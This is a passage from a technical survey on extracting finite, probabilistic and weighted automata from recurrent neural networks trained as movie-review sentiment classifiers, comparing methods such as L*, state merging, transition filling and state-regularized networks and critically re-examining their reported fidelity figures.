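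More time would probably not produce a readable explanation either. An automaton with 134 states, like the one for email addresses, would have 2.8 million rules over RTMR's vocabulary. Grouping words into classes would shrink the alphabet, but it requires knowing which words the network treats alike, which is part of what the extraction is supposed to show.

### Limits that apply to any algorithm

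A small vocabulary would not make equivalence queries easy. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can answer them in every case for one class of networks. These networks are language models, which give each string a probability or weight instead of a label. They have one hidden layer, use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and calculate with fractions of unlimited precision.

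The proof uses an alphabet with a single symbol, a. A one-state probabilistic automaton gives the string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Marzouk and de la Higuera then build a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, while it reads the string. The network assigns the same probabilities as the automaton unless the simulated machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether the two are equivalent could therefore decide whether any program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent. An algorithm can decide equivalence on strings up to a given length, but this takes exponential time in the worst case.

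If the network's probabilities sum to 1 over all strings, an algorithm can decide whether the network and the automaton give any string probabilities that differ by more than a chosen amount c. It checks strings one by one until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the probability in both models. No remaining string can have a probability above c in either model, so the difference cannot exceed c. With a limit on string length, the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the length-limited problem is also NP-hard for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision.

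Unlike these networks, review classifiers output a label, usually use tanh or similar functions, and run on computers with limited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open the case of tanh. They also leave open whether an algorithm can compare a DFA with the set of strings to which a network gives at least some chosen probability, which is the closest thing in their paper to a yes-or-no classifier. For ReLU networks, the answer seems to be no. Their paper shows that no algorithm can always tell whether this set is empty, and checking that is the same as comparing the set with a DFA that rejects everything.

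Limited precision makes the question decidable in principle, because a network with finitely many possible hidden states is a finite automaton. But a hidden state of ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ (about 10⁹⁶) possible values, too many to check one by one, so researchers have to estimate fidelity from a sample of texts.

### Newer methods

Two later methods reduce the computation needed for parts of the process, but researchers have tested both only on formal languages with two or three symbols. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep L* but replace the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting hidden states, which takes only a few arithmetic operations to compute. They trained LSTMs and GRUs on 27 languages and allowed ten seconds per extraction. The automata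 matched 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs on all test strings.

One of their failures shows how quickly the number of states can grow. The language is the set of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1, so an automaton has to remember the last five symbols, which takes 2⁵ = 32 states. The automaton extracted from the LSTM had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of strings. A review classifier that tracked the exact order of the last few opinion words would raise the same problem.

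The boundary takes less computation, but it does not reduce the number of membership queries. The new search for counterexamples also goes through strings in order of length. There are only 65,534 binary strings of 1 to 15 symbols, but RTMR's vocabulary allows about 441 million two-word texts.

State merging avoids equivalence queries. The method in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* builds a tree from a fixed set of strings, with one state for each prefix. It then merges two states if the network gives both prefixes the same label and its hidden states after reading them point in almost the same direction. With 300 strings, it recovered the correct automaton in every run for six of the seven Tomita grammars, and in three of five runs for the other. Extraction became easier as training continued after the networks had reached perfect accuracy, apparently because hidden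 states with the same role moved closer together.

This approach could handle a large vocabulary more easily, because the tree contains only words that occur in the chosen texts. Merrill and Tsilivis, who developed it, leave larger alphabets to future work. But if a state has no transition for the next word, their automaton moves to an error state and rejects the whole string. A single word in an unfamiliar place would therefore make the label negative, however enthusiastic the rest of the review.

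L* could also be applied to transformers, since membership queries need only labels. The guided search for counterexamples does not carry over directly, because a standard transformer has no hidden state of fixed size to divide into regions. Random sampling would still work, but it would have the same weakness it showed on parentheses. The table would be no smaller, because transformers usually read text as word fragments from a list of tens of thousands.

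## Do probabilistic transitions make the summary more accurate?

LISOR keeps only the most frequent transition for each word. Dong and colleagues keep every transition and use the frequencies as probabilities. On short reviews, their automata agree with the networks far more often than LISOR's do. However, their automata also read the network's sequence of clusters instead of the words, and this change probably explains most of the improvement.

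### From traces to a probabilistic automaton

Dong and colleagues cluster the hidden states with k-means, as LISOR does. They add a start symbol to the front of each text's trace of cluster numbers and a label to the end, P for positive or N for negative. With two clusters, the automaton's alphabet has five symbols (the start symbol, 0, 1, P and N), however large the reviews' vocabulary is.

They then arrange the traces in a frequency prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct prefix and records how many traces begin with it. In their example, 80 traces begin with cluster a. Of these, 50 continue with a and 30 with b, so the next step is a with probability 50/80 = 0.625 and b with probability 30/80 = 0.375. The full tree reproduces the training traces exactly but is far too large to read.

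To shrink it, they use an existing algorithm, AAlergia, which merges two nodes if both end in the same symbol and have similar futures. For every possible continuation, the two nodes' probabilities may differ by at most

√(6ε log F(n) / F(n)) + √(6ε log F(n′) / F(n′))

where F(n) is the number of traces that pass through node n, and ε is a constant that they set to 64. The idea is to allow larger differences between nodes with little data. But with ε = 64 and natural logarithms, a node with 100 traces contributes about 4.2 to the limit, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Any node with between 2 and about 3,000 traces therefore passes the test automatically. With two clusters, the tree would shrink to the smallest possible automaton almost regardless of how the network behaved, unless the program differs from the printed formula.

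The user chooses a target fidelity. The method starts with two clusters, builds an automaton, measures its fidelity and adds one cluster at a time until it reaches the target or runs out of time.

### A sentence in the five-state automaton

Dong and colleagues print one complete automaton, extracted with two clusters from a GRU trained on RTMR. It has a start state, one state for each cluster and one for each label. A table gives the probability of each transition.

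| Current state | To cluster 0 | To cluster 1 | Ends as positive | Ends as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0525 | 0.9475 | – | – |
| Cluster 0 | 0.8413 | 0.0399 | 0.1155 | 0.0033 |
| Cluster 1 | 0.0710 | 0.8466 | 0.0123 | 0.0702 |

The trace of the sentence about the "fine little amuse-bouche" ends in cluster 0. The automaton then has to give a probability that the sentence is positive. Let p₀ be the probability of eventually reaching the positive label from cluster 0, and p₁ the same probability from cluster 1. Each is the chance of ending as positive at once plus the chance of doing so after a further step:

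p₀ = 0.1155 + 0.8413 p₀ + 0.0399 p₁

p₁ = 0.0123 + 0.0710 p₀ + 0.8466 p₁

The solution is p₀ ≈ 0.846 and p₁ ≈ 0.472. The value of p₀ matches the 0.8463 that Dong and colleagues report, and the automaton labels the sentence positive. They do not report p₁, but it follows from their transition probabilities.

These probabilities apply to a sentence that may still continue, but this one has finished. Of the training sentences that ended in cluster 0, 97% were labelled positive (0.1155 / (0.1155 + 0.0033)), compared with 15% for cluster 1. Both calculations give the same verdicts, but 0.8463 understates how strongly ending in cluster 0 is associated with a positive label.

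The same probabilities also give a rough picture of how the GRU behaves. About 5% of sentences are in cluster 0 after their first word, but about 42% end there. A sentence crosses between the clusters 0.64 times on average, so many sentences either stay in cluster 1 or move to cluster 0 once. Cluster 1 probably contains states from early in a sentence, when the sentiment is still undecided, as well as states where the GRU has settled on negative. That would explain why p₁ is so close to one half.

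### The results on short reviews

Dong and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with one layer of 512 hidden units, about fifty times as many as in each layer of Hou and Zhou's networks. They used all of RTMR, with 8,528 sentences for training and 2,134 for testing. From IMDB, they kept only reviews of 50 words or fewer to save time, with 3,730 for training and 933 for testing. These make up about 9% of the dataset and are at most about a quarter as long as a typical review.

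| Dataset and network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTMR, LSTM | 0.7746 | 0.7601 | 0.9349 |
| RTMR, GRU | 0.7732 | 0.7629 | 0.9203 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.8435 | 0.8264 | 0.9528 |
| IMDB, GRU | 0.8424 | 0.7964 | 0.8553 |

These automata come from a search with a target fidelity of 0.99 and a time limit of 400 seconds. None of the four reached 0.99 on the test set, so the search probably ran out of time. In that case it returns the last automaton it built, even if an earlier one had higher fidelity.

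In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues compared their method with LISOR using 2 to 10 clusters. They report average fidelities of 89% on RTMR and 96% on IMDB, against 64% and 62% for LISOR. In the table, by contrast, fidelity is higher on RTMR than on IMDB, averaging about 93% and 90% across the two networks.

The two experiments chose the number of clusters differently, which probably accounts for much of this. On IMDB, adding clusters sometimes lowered fidelity, so the last automaton in a timed search could easily be worse than one with fewer clusters. The experiments may also have used different networks. The IMDB LSTM has an accuracy of 90.95% in the charts for the LISOR comparison but 84.35% in the list of trained networks.

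### What does the fidelity measure?

Dong and colleagues acknowledge their automaton's main limitation, which is that it predicts a label from the network's trace and not from the text. They argue that it does not need to work as a standalone classifier because it is meant to help people interpret the network. Their automaton is therefore trace-driven, whereas LISOR's is text-driven because it needs only the words.

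To use a trace-driven automaton on a new review, someone must first run the network on the whole review and assign every hidden state to a cluster. By then the network has already computed the hidden state that determines its label.

The five-state automaton's output depends only on the cluster that contains the last hidden state. It outputs "positive" for cluster 0, because p₀ is above one half, and "negative" for cluster 1. Replacing the probabilities with each cluster's most frequent outcome would not change these outputs, since cluster 0 mostly leads to "positive" and cluster 1 mostly to "negative". Probabilistic transitions therefore do not improve this automaton's accuracy or fidelity.

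The automaton's fidelity measures how well two divisions of the final hidden states agree. The network's classifier separates positive from negative reviews with a flat boundary through the 512-dimensional space of hidden states. K-means with two clusters also produces a flat boundary, halfway between the two cluster centres. The automaton matches the network whenever a review's final hidden state falls on corresponding sides of the two boundaries.

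The published transition probabilities imply that the two boundaries agree on about 90% of the training sentences. This assumes that the label at the end of each trace is the network's prediction rather than the reviewer's label, which the paper does not make explicit. If it were the reviewer's label, the last cluster would predict reviewers' labels with about 90% accuracy, which is hard to believe because the GRU's accuracy on the same sentences was only 81%.

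Training moves the network's final hidden states into two groups that roughly match the labels. This finding describes only the end of the computation. It does not show which words moved the hidden state from one group to the other, which is what a reader would most like to know about a movie review classifier.

This also affects the comparison with LISOR, which has to compute its final state from the words, so one wrong transition late in a review can change its classification. The trace-driven automaton receives the final cluster directly from the network. If LISOR received it too, it could output the label of that cluster's centre and would probably come close to 90% on RTMR. It scored 64%, which suggests that it read the words, as Hou and Zhou designed it to. Dong and colleagues attribute their higher fidelity to keeping all the transitions, but a fair test of probabilistic transitions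 would give both automata the same input.

Larger automata can use more than the last cluster, because two states may share a cluster but differ in what came before. An easy way to check whether this helps is to label each test review by the majority label of its last cluster alone and compare the result with the full automaton's. Dong and colleagues do not report such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the fidelity in their results comes from the transitions.

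Later work has used similar measures under the stronger name "faithfulness". *DeepSeer* (2023) presents an interactive tool that groups a recurrent network's hidden states into a state diagram, so that users can explore and debug the network. It measures the faithfulness of the grouping by how consistently the simplified model and the original make the same predictions, which this report calls fidelity.

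### More clusters, many more states

Dong and colleagues expected more clusters to give a larger but more accurate automaton, and their search relies on this. The table shows the number of states in the automata extracted from GRUs. The smallest possible automaton has three more states than clusters, one for the start and two for the labels.

| Clusters | Smallest possible | RTMR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
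| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 46 |
| 6 | 9 | 18 | 46 |
| 8 | 11 | 12 | 567 |
| 10 | 13 | 48 | 1,505 |

On RTMR, fidelity rose slightly but consistently with more clusters. On IMDB, it sometimes fell, while the automaton grew from 5 states to 1,505. The largest automaton has about 150 states per cluster and one state for every 2.5 training reviews. It is nearly a list of the training traces, which makes it unusable as a summary.

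Dong and colleagues suspect that the IMDB network is too complicated for the merging algorithm to find a concise automaton. The merging formula may also contribute. A node that only one trace passes through adds nothing to the permitted difference, because log 1 = 0, so it is hard to merge with a node that has a lot of data. More clusters produce more distinct traces and so more of these nodes. IMDB also has fewer than half as many training texts as RTMR.

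When the search cannot reach its target, it keeps adding clusters, so it can replace a five-state automaton with one that is hundreds of times larger and no more faithful to the network's labels. Keeping the best automaton found so far would avoid a loss of fidelity, and penalising extra states would favour automata that people can read.

### Detecting altered reviews

A trace-driven automaton may be more useful as a monitor, which runs alongside the network and already has access to its hidden states. Dong and colleagues tested this on adversarial texts, which are reviews changed slightly to make the network mislabel them. They made the changes with an existing program, TextBugger.

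Programs that alter reviews to fool a classifier usually change a review just enough to push it across the network's decision boundary. Dong and colleagues therefore expected the automaton to give the network's label a high probability on an ordinary review and a lower one on an altered review. Their score is the automaton's probability for the network's label divided by its probability for the other label, and they treat a low score as a sign that the review may have been altered.

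The reported average AUC is 0.85 on RTMR and 0.93 on IMDB. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary review scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Clusters | RTMR, LSTM | RTMR, GRU | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5745 | 0.6794 | 0.7670 | 0.7014 |
| 4 | 0.8101 | 0.7800 | 0.8771 | 0.8756 |
| 6 | 0.8328 | 0.8183 | 0.8949 | 0.9163 |
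| 8 | 0.8453 | 0.8409 | 0.9274 | 0.9323 |
| 10 | 0.8479 | 0.8459 | 0.9173 | 0.9228 |

The reported averages match the mean of the two networks at the best number of clusters, which is ten for RTMR and eight for IMDB. Over all five settings, the means are about 0.79 and 0.87. The description of the test set is also slightly inconsistent, because it lists 1,000 ordinary reviews from each dataset, but the IMDB test set has only 933.

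Dong and colleagues found no clear relationship between detection and fidelity, and left the question for later work. One possible reason is that the five-state automaton's score depends only on the last cluster and the network's label, so it can take just four values. For the GRU on RTMR these are about 5.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.2. An automaton can therefore match most of the network's labels without separating confident classifications from marginal ones. More clusters allow finer distinctions, even when they don't raise fidelity. But the best detector for the IMDB GRU used eight clusters and so had 567 states, far too many for a reader to use as an explanation.

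It is also unclear whether detecting altered reviews requires an automaton. If these reviews lie just past the decision boundary, the network's probability for its predicted label should be close to one half, and a low probability could serve as the warning. Dong and colleagues do not compare their score with this simpler one.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to large language models, usually to detect errors. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) compresses a language model's hidden vectors to a few dimensions, groups them into boxes or clusters, and fits probabilistic models to the resulting traces to detect hallucinations (false statements generated by the language model). *LUNA* (2023) uses similar models to detect both hallucinations and inputs unlike the expected data. Its examples of such inputs include one from SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews. In one of its hallucination examples,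 the trace enters an abnormal state at the word "denser". A model built from traces can thus indicate where something went wrong, but it doesn't give a rule for the word's effect in other text.

### Putting the inputs back

Transitions can be probabilistic and still depend on the input word. A researcher can count the network's moves separately for each word, as LISOR does, and keep all the frequencies. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) uses one matrix of transition probabilities per word. The resulting automaton is text-driven, but it again needs enough data for every word in the vocabulary.

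*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents another way to keep the inputs. Like Dong and colleagues' method, it builds a prefix tree from the network's traces and merges similar states. But each transition carries a range of input values, so one transition can cover infinitely many inputs. For reviews, a range could in principle cover many words with similar vectors.

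Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars and on numerical versions that replace the two symbols with positive and negative numbers. Fidelity on the numerical versions ranged from 62.75% to 99.14%. The researcher must divide the possible inputs into classes beforehand, and if the classes are too coarse, the method can't build a valid tree. In these tests, dividing the numbers by sign was enough. The 300-number word vectors of a review classifier have no obvious division, and the paper leaves practical applications to future work.

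## How do weighted automata handle words the data rarely shows?

A weighted automaton that reads text needs a row of transition probabilities for every pair of word and state. Most of these pairs never occur in the data, because most words in a vocabulary are rare. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, call this problem transition sparsity. They estimate a word's missing rows from the states in which it did occur. Their method raised fidelity considerably on news titles and less on online comments, but they did not test it on movie reviews.

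### How often does a typical word occur?

In natural language, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one. If a dataset has N words in total and m different ones, the word of rank i occurs about N / (i ln m) times. The median word has rank m/2, so it occurs about 2N / (m ln m) times.

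The news titles contain 205,927 words, 20,317 of them distinct, and the median word occurs about twice. The automaton for these titles has 40 states, and each word's matrix has one row per state, so a word that occurs twice provides data for at most two of its 40 rows.

Most words are rare in film reviews too. RTMR has 20,995 different words and an estimated 210,000 to 260,000 words in total, which gives a median of about two occurrences per word. IMDB has 388,441 different words and some 11 to 13.5 million in total, which gives a median of only four or five. IMDB is about fifty times as long as RTMR, but its vocabulary is also far larger, so collecting more reviews would raise the median only slowly.

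### Filling the missing rows

Wei and colleagues run the network's classifier after every word and cluster the resulting label probabilities instead of the hidden states. With two labels, each cluster is a range of a single number, such as a 60% to 70% probability of "positive", so every state has an obvious meaning. But very different hidden states can give the same probability, so if "not" leaves the probability unchanged, the automaton keeps no record of it.

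Weighted automaton extraction counts each word's transitions in a matrix T_w, as LISOR does. It then divides each count T_w(i, j) by its row total to get the transition probability E_w(i, j). An empty row has a total of zero, so its probabilities can't be calculated this way.

The simplest remedy, null filling, fills the missing row with zeros. This removes all the weight in that state, so a text may score zero for every label after a few rare words. Uniform filling gives every next state the same probability, which preserves the weight but ignores the word. *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the row of a similar word. This requires a search for similar words whenever a new text reaches a missing row.

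The method that Wei and colleagues propose, empirical filling, uses the same word's transitions from other states:

E_w(i, j) = r · [Σ_k e^(−d(i,k)) T_w(k, j)] / [Σ_l Σ_k e^(−d(i,k)) T_w(k, l)] + (1 − r) · δ(i, j)

Here d(i, k) is the distance between the average label probabilities of clusters i and k, so similar states count for more. δ(i, j) is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With probability r, the automaton follows the pooled transitions from other states, and otherwise it stays in its current state, because many words hardly affect the network's output. Wei and colleagues set r to 0.3.

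Suppose an automaton has a negative and a positive state, whose average probabilities of "positive" are 0.2 and 0.8. "Flawless" occurs four times, always when the automaton is in the positive state, and the automaton stays there each time. The word's row for the positive state is therefore (0, 1), and its row for the negative state is missing. With only one other state to use, the distance cancels out, and the missing row becomes 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3). The table shows what happens if the automaton is in the negative state just before a review's last word, "flawless".

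| Method | Stays negative | Moves to positive | Final probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null filling | 0 | 0 | none, since both labels score 0 |
| Uniform filling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Empirical filling | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Empirical filling with context adjustment | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

With more than two states, the distances matter, but their effect is limited. Two sets of label probabilities are never more than √2 apart, so the nearest state is weighted at most e^√2 ≈ 4.1 times as heavily as the farthest. The formula also adds up observation counts, so five observations in the most distant state outweigh one in an almost identical state.

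### Keeping context and adding data

The last row of the table includes a second step, which Wei and colleagues apply to every word's matrix to preserve information from earlier in the text:

Ê_w = c · I + (1 − c) · E_w

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, and c is the probability of staying in the current state whatever the word is. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the new score is the average score the text would get if each word were independently deleted with probability c. A misleading transition near the end therefore distorts the score less, but an informative one also has less effect.

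Zhang and colleagues had preserved context differently, by combining each state with the one before it. On ten benchmarks with alphabets of at most 60 symbols, this raised average agreement with the network from 0.75 to 0.83. For reviews, pairing states would make the sparsity worse, because 40 states can form 1,600 pairs, and each pair needs its own row for every word.

Wei and colleagues also create extra texts for the network to read. In the 2023 version of their method, they replace each word with probability 0.4 by one of its five nearest neighbours among the word vectors, then replace each remaining word with probability 0.2 by a marker for an unknown word. In their example, "I really like this movie", the marker replaces "really" and "appreciate" replaces "like". The marker gives the automaton a rule for words outside its vocabulary.

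The new texts do not need correct labels, because the extraction uses only the network's outputs. Even if a replacement reverses the meaning of a review, the recorded transition is still one that the network makes. However, too many odd texts could fill the automaton with transitions that rarely occur in real reviews.

### How much does each step help?

Wei and colleagues trained one LSTM to sort news titles into seven topics and another to label Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or not. The LSTMs had accuracies of 81% and 90%. The automata had 40 clusters for the titles and 20 for the comments.

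| Method | Fidelity, news titles | Fidelity, comments |
|---|---|---|
| Null filling | 26% | 57% |
| Uniform filling | 60% | 86% |
| Empirical filling | 80% | 91% |
| … with context adjustment | 82% | 92% |
| … and extra texts | 84% | 94% |

Replacing uniform filling with empirical filling accounts for 20 of the 24 percentage points gained on titles and five of the eight gained on comments. The later steps add only one or two points each. With one network per dataset, it is hard to know whether such small gains would recur with other networks.

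*Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) also compares the automaton's probabilities with the network's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On titles, empirical filling reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.10. The context adjustment then raised it to 0.13, even though it brought the automaton's labels closer to the network's.

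The 2023 paper also tests values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and those below 0.5 work best, so staying in the current state seems to be a good default. The paper does not test the obvious baseline of r = 0, where the automaton skips any word that has no data for the current state, so it is unclear how much the pooled transitions contribute.

Fidelity fell steadily with null and uniform filling as the number of clusters rose from 10 to 50. This supports the suspicion that Hou and Zhou's automata did best with two clusters because there was too little data for more.

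### Would it work on movie reviews?

Sparsity depends only on word counts, so it also occurs in movie reviews, and the same filling formula applies. The fidelity scores are much less likely to carry over. News titles average about ten words, roughly half the length of an RTMR sentence and far shorter than an IMDB review, so an automaton has fewer steps in which to make an error. A single word such as "basketball" or an insult may also determine the topic of a title or the toxicity of a comment. A film review often contains both praise and blame, and its label depends on how the network combines them.

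The 94% on comments therefore does not predict the result on reviews, even though both tasks have two labels. It is also not directly comparable with LISOR's 64% on RTMR, because the texts and networks differ. Running Wei and colleagues' method on RTMR would be a fairer test.

### A word as a matrix

A word's matrix describes its effect on the network from every state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with their news classifier and the title "recipes for health roasted leeks". Before "health", the automaton is in state q0 with probability 0.89. The word "health" moves it from q0 to q1 with probability 0.56 and to q2 with probability 0.42. From q1, the automaton moves to q2 with probability 0.83, and from q2 it always stays there. Texts that end in q2 have a 94% probability of the label "health", so the word acts as a gradual version of a setting word.

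The 2023 paper joins the rows of each matrix end to end to form a vector, which it calls a Transition Matrix Embedding (TME). For 40 states, a TME has 1,600 numbers. Two words with similar TMEs have similar effects on the network, at least as the automaton represents them.

To make the TMEs readable, the paper reduces each one to an influence score, the average change in label probabilities when the network reads the word:

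IS(w) = Σ_i u_i Σ_j E_w(i, j) (p_j − p_i)

Here u_i is the share of the time the network spends in state i, and p_i gives that state's average label probabilities. The highest-scoring words for the topic "Health" include "disease", "cancer" and "asthma", but also "crackers". The paper leaves out the word lists for toxic comments because of their language, so it has no lists for a classifier with two labels.

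The scores of rare words depend heavily on the filling formula. Suppose the two-state automaton spends half its time in each state and c is 0.2. If "wonderful" occurs in both states and always leads to positive, its influence score for "positive" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. "Flawless" also always led to positive, but its score is 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.072. It is lower only because "flawless" never occurred in the negative state, yet a reader might wrongly conclude that the network responds more weakly to the word.

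### Comparing words

The contrastive explanations compare TMEs with GloVe vectors, which represent words by how they are used in general text. A collaborative pair, such as "cannes" and "bieber", has similar TMEs but distant GloVe vectors. Both of these words indicate entertainment news. An adversarial pair, such as "exercise" and "sports", has similar GloVe vectors but different TMEs. The network gave "exercise helps her age swimmingly" a 98.9% probability of being health news, but when "sports" replaced "exercise", it gave a 92.7% probability of sports news.

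In a larger test on titles, replacing the most influential word in each text with a GloVe neighbour misled the network in 17% of cases, compared with 34% or 44% for adversarial pairs, depending on how close the GloVe vectors had to be. On comments, the figures were 6% for GloVe neighbours and 11% or 15% for adversarial pairs. The TMEs therefore help predict which substitutions will change the network's output, which is better evidence than a plausible word list.

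The adversarial substitutions are weaker evidence that the network was wrong. The published pairs include "yemen" and "usa", and "wall" and "behind", which are not synonyms, so some substitutions may have changed the correct label too.

### Is this more than a list of word scores?

In the two-state automaton, influence scores alone don't distinguish a word that keeps every state unchanged from one that swaps the states. Both words score zero, although their TMEs are opposite. The swapping word scores zero because its gains from the negative state cancel its losses from the positive one.

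The full matrices contain more information, because they show how a word's effect depends on the words before it. An easy test of whether this matters in practice is to add up the influence scores of a text's words and predict the label with the highest total. If this predicted the network's labels as well as the automaton does, the states would contribute little. The 2023 paper does not report such a comparison.

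A matrix with 400 or 1,600 entries is also too large to read. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) note that an automaton can be too complex to serve as its own explanation. They propose a way to find the smallest sets of input symbols that explain one decision, and the smallest changes that would reverse it. This could reduce the explanation for a review to a few words, but those words would explain the automaton's decision, so they would be of little use when the network labels the review differently.

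### Reading vectors instead of words

The network can process rare words because it takes word vectors as input and can process any vector. An automaton could do something similar by grouping the vectors. Van der Wart (2020), in *Explaining recurrent neural networks using rule extraction*, converted the numerical inputs of a botnet-detection network into symbols and extracted weighted automata and DFAs. The automata had good fidelity but were too complex to explain the network's behaviour as a whole.

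The lattice automata of Slimi and colleagues read word vectors directly. Each transition has a box, which is a range of values with limits for every number in the vector. When the algorithm merges two transitions, it replaces their boxes with the smallest box that contains both. The automaton can therefore handle a rare word without data for that word if its vector falls inside an existing box.

A new word may seldom fall inside a box when each word is represented by 300 numbers. Suppose a box spans the range of 100 words in each dimension, and a new word comes from the same distribution. The new word falls within the range in any one dimension with probability 99/101. If the dimensions were independent, it would fall within all 300 ranges only about 0.25% of the time. A box built from 1,000 words would contain the new word about 55% of the time. These are rough estimates because the dimensions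 of real word vectors are not independent.

If no box contains the next input, the automaton rejects the text. In Slimi and colleagues' tests on sequences of numbers, wrong rejections were more common than wrong acceptances for six of the seven languages. For the worst language, the automaton wrongly rejected 37.19% of sequences and wrongly accepted 0.06%. Slimi and colleagues attribute this to having too few training sequences, which is the same sparsity problem. They mention sentiment analysis as a possible use but report no results on it.

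Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, avoid gaps in the data by running the model on every combination of words up to a chosen length. They arrange the outputs in a Hankel matrix, which resembles the L* table but contains numbers instead of labels. If the full matrix has finite rank, that rank is the number of states a weighted automaton needs. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the transition weights.

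This method needs no filling formula, but the matrix grows exponentially with the length of the text. With RTMR's vocabulary, openings and endings of at most one word already produce 441 million entries. Allowing two words in each would require about 2 × 10¹⁷ entries and still cover only texts of up to four words. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer.

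## Can a classifier be trained so that its states can be read off?

The methods discussed so far approximate a trained network's hidden states with a few clusters. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that any recurrent network on a real computer is already a finite automaton, but its number of states grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang and Niepert (2019) therefore build a short list of states into the network before training it. Under certain conditions, the result is exactly an automaton. Their most accurate film-review classifier does not meet those conditions, so its readable states may leave out much of the information it stores.

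Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, extend the method and add more experiments. (Cheng Wang, the first author of both papers, is not the Qinglong Wang who tested extraction on the Tomita grammars.)

### Moving between centroids

An ordinary recurrent network passes each new hidden state straight on to the next step. A state-regularized network adds a stage in between. It first computes a vector u_t from the previous hidden state and the new word, as usual. It then compares u_t with k centroids, s_1 to s_k, which are vectors of the same size as the hidden state, and converts the comparisons into probabilities with a softmax:

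α_i = exp(u_t · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_t · s_j / τ)

The dot product u_t · s_i is the score of centroid i, and the temperature τ controls how much of the probability goes to the centroid with the highest score. Two centroids with scores of 2 and 1 get the following probabilities.

| Temperature | First centroid | Second centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

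Unlike LISOR's cluster centres, these centroids are weights of the network, and training adjusts them along with all the others.

The network can use the probabilities to set its next hidden state in several ways:

- The sampled variant draws one centroid at random according to the probabilities.
- The hard variant moves to the most probable centroid.
- The mixed variant takes a weighted average of all the centroids, h_t = Σ α_i s_i.

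Training works by small adjustments, so it can't handle abrupt jumps from one centroid to another. In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the hard variant with a low temperature. For the sampled variant, they use the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the scores before converting them into probabilities. Their default is the mixed variant with a temperature of 1, which needs no approximation.

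The mixed variant leaves the hidden state continuous, because a network can mix ten centroids in infinitely many proportions. Specifying one mixture takes nine numbers, since the proportions sum to 1. That is a tight limit for a network with 256 hidden units, but it is almost as many numbers as Hou and Zhou's networks had in each layer.

### When the network is an automaton

By the first of two theorems, a network that samples a single centroid after each word and carries nothing else forward behaves exactly like a probabilistic automaton with k states. By the second, a network that carries forward only a sampled centroid or a mixture of centroids becomes a deterministic automaton as the temperature approaches zero.

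If the network is at centroid s_i, the next step depends only on s_i and the vector of the next word. The network therefore produces the same probabilities whatever the earlier words were, which makes it a probabilistic automaton. Near a temperature of zero, the highest-scoring centroid takes all the probability, so the state and the word together determine the next state, provided no two centroids tie for the highest score. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses similar reasoning to extract automata from ordinary recurrent networks. If two sequences produce exactly the same hidden state, they will still share a hidden state after both receive the same further input.

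Both theorems exclude LSTMs. Wang and colleagues state the condition as having no "∞-memory", meaning that the network carries only hidden states with values in a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. GRUs meet this condition, but an LSTM's cell state has no fixed range. The proof needs a stricter condition, that the network carries no second vector at all, because even a bounded one could make the next step depend on earlier words.

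A network that met the conditions would also solve the problem of rare words. A researcher could run every word in the vocabulary from each centroid, including words that never follow that state in the data. With ten centroids and RTMR's vocabulary, the number of steps is a tenth of the number of queries L* needs for ten states and ten endings. The resulting table would have no gaps, and for the hard variant its fidelity would be 100% by construction. Wang and colleagues instead count transitions on a set of texts and keep the most frequent, as LISOR does, which would leave gaps for rare words.

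Wang and Niepert tested extraction on the seven Tomita grammars, using GRUs with 100 hidden units and 50 centroids. For five of the grammars, they recovered the smallest correct automaton, and the network used only as many centroids as the grammar needed. They could not extract the correct automaton for the other two, which neither the ordinary GRU nor the state-regularized one learned perfectly.

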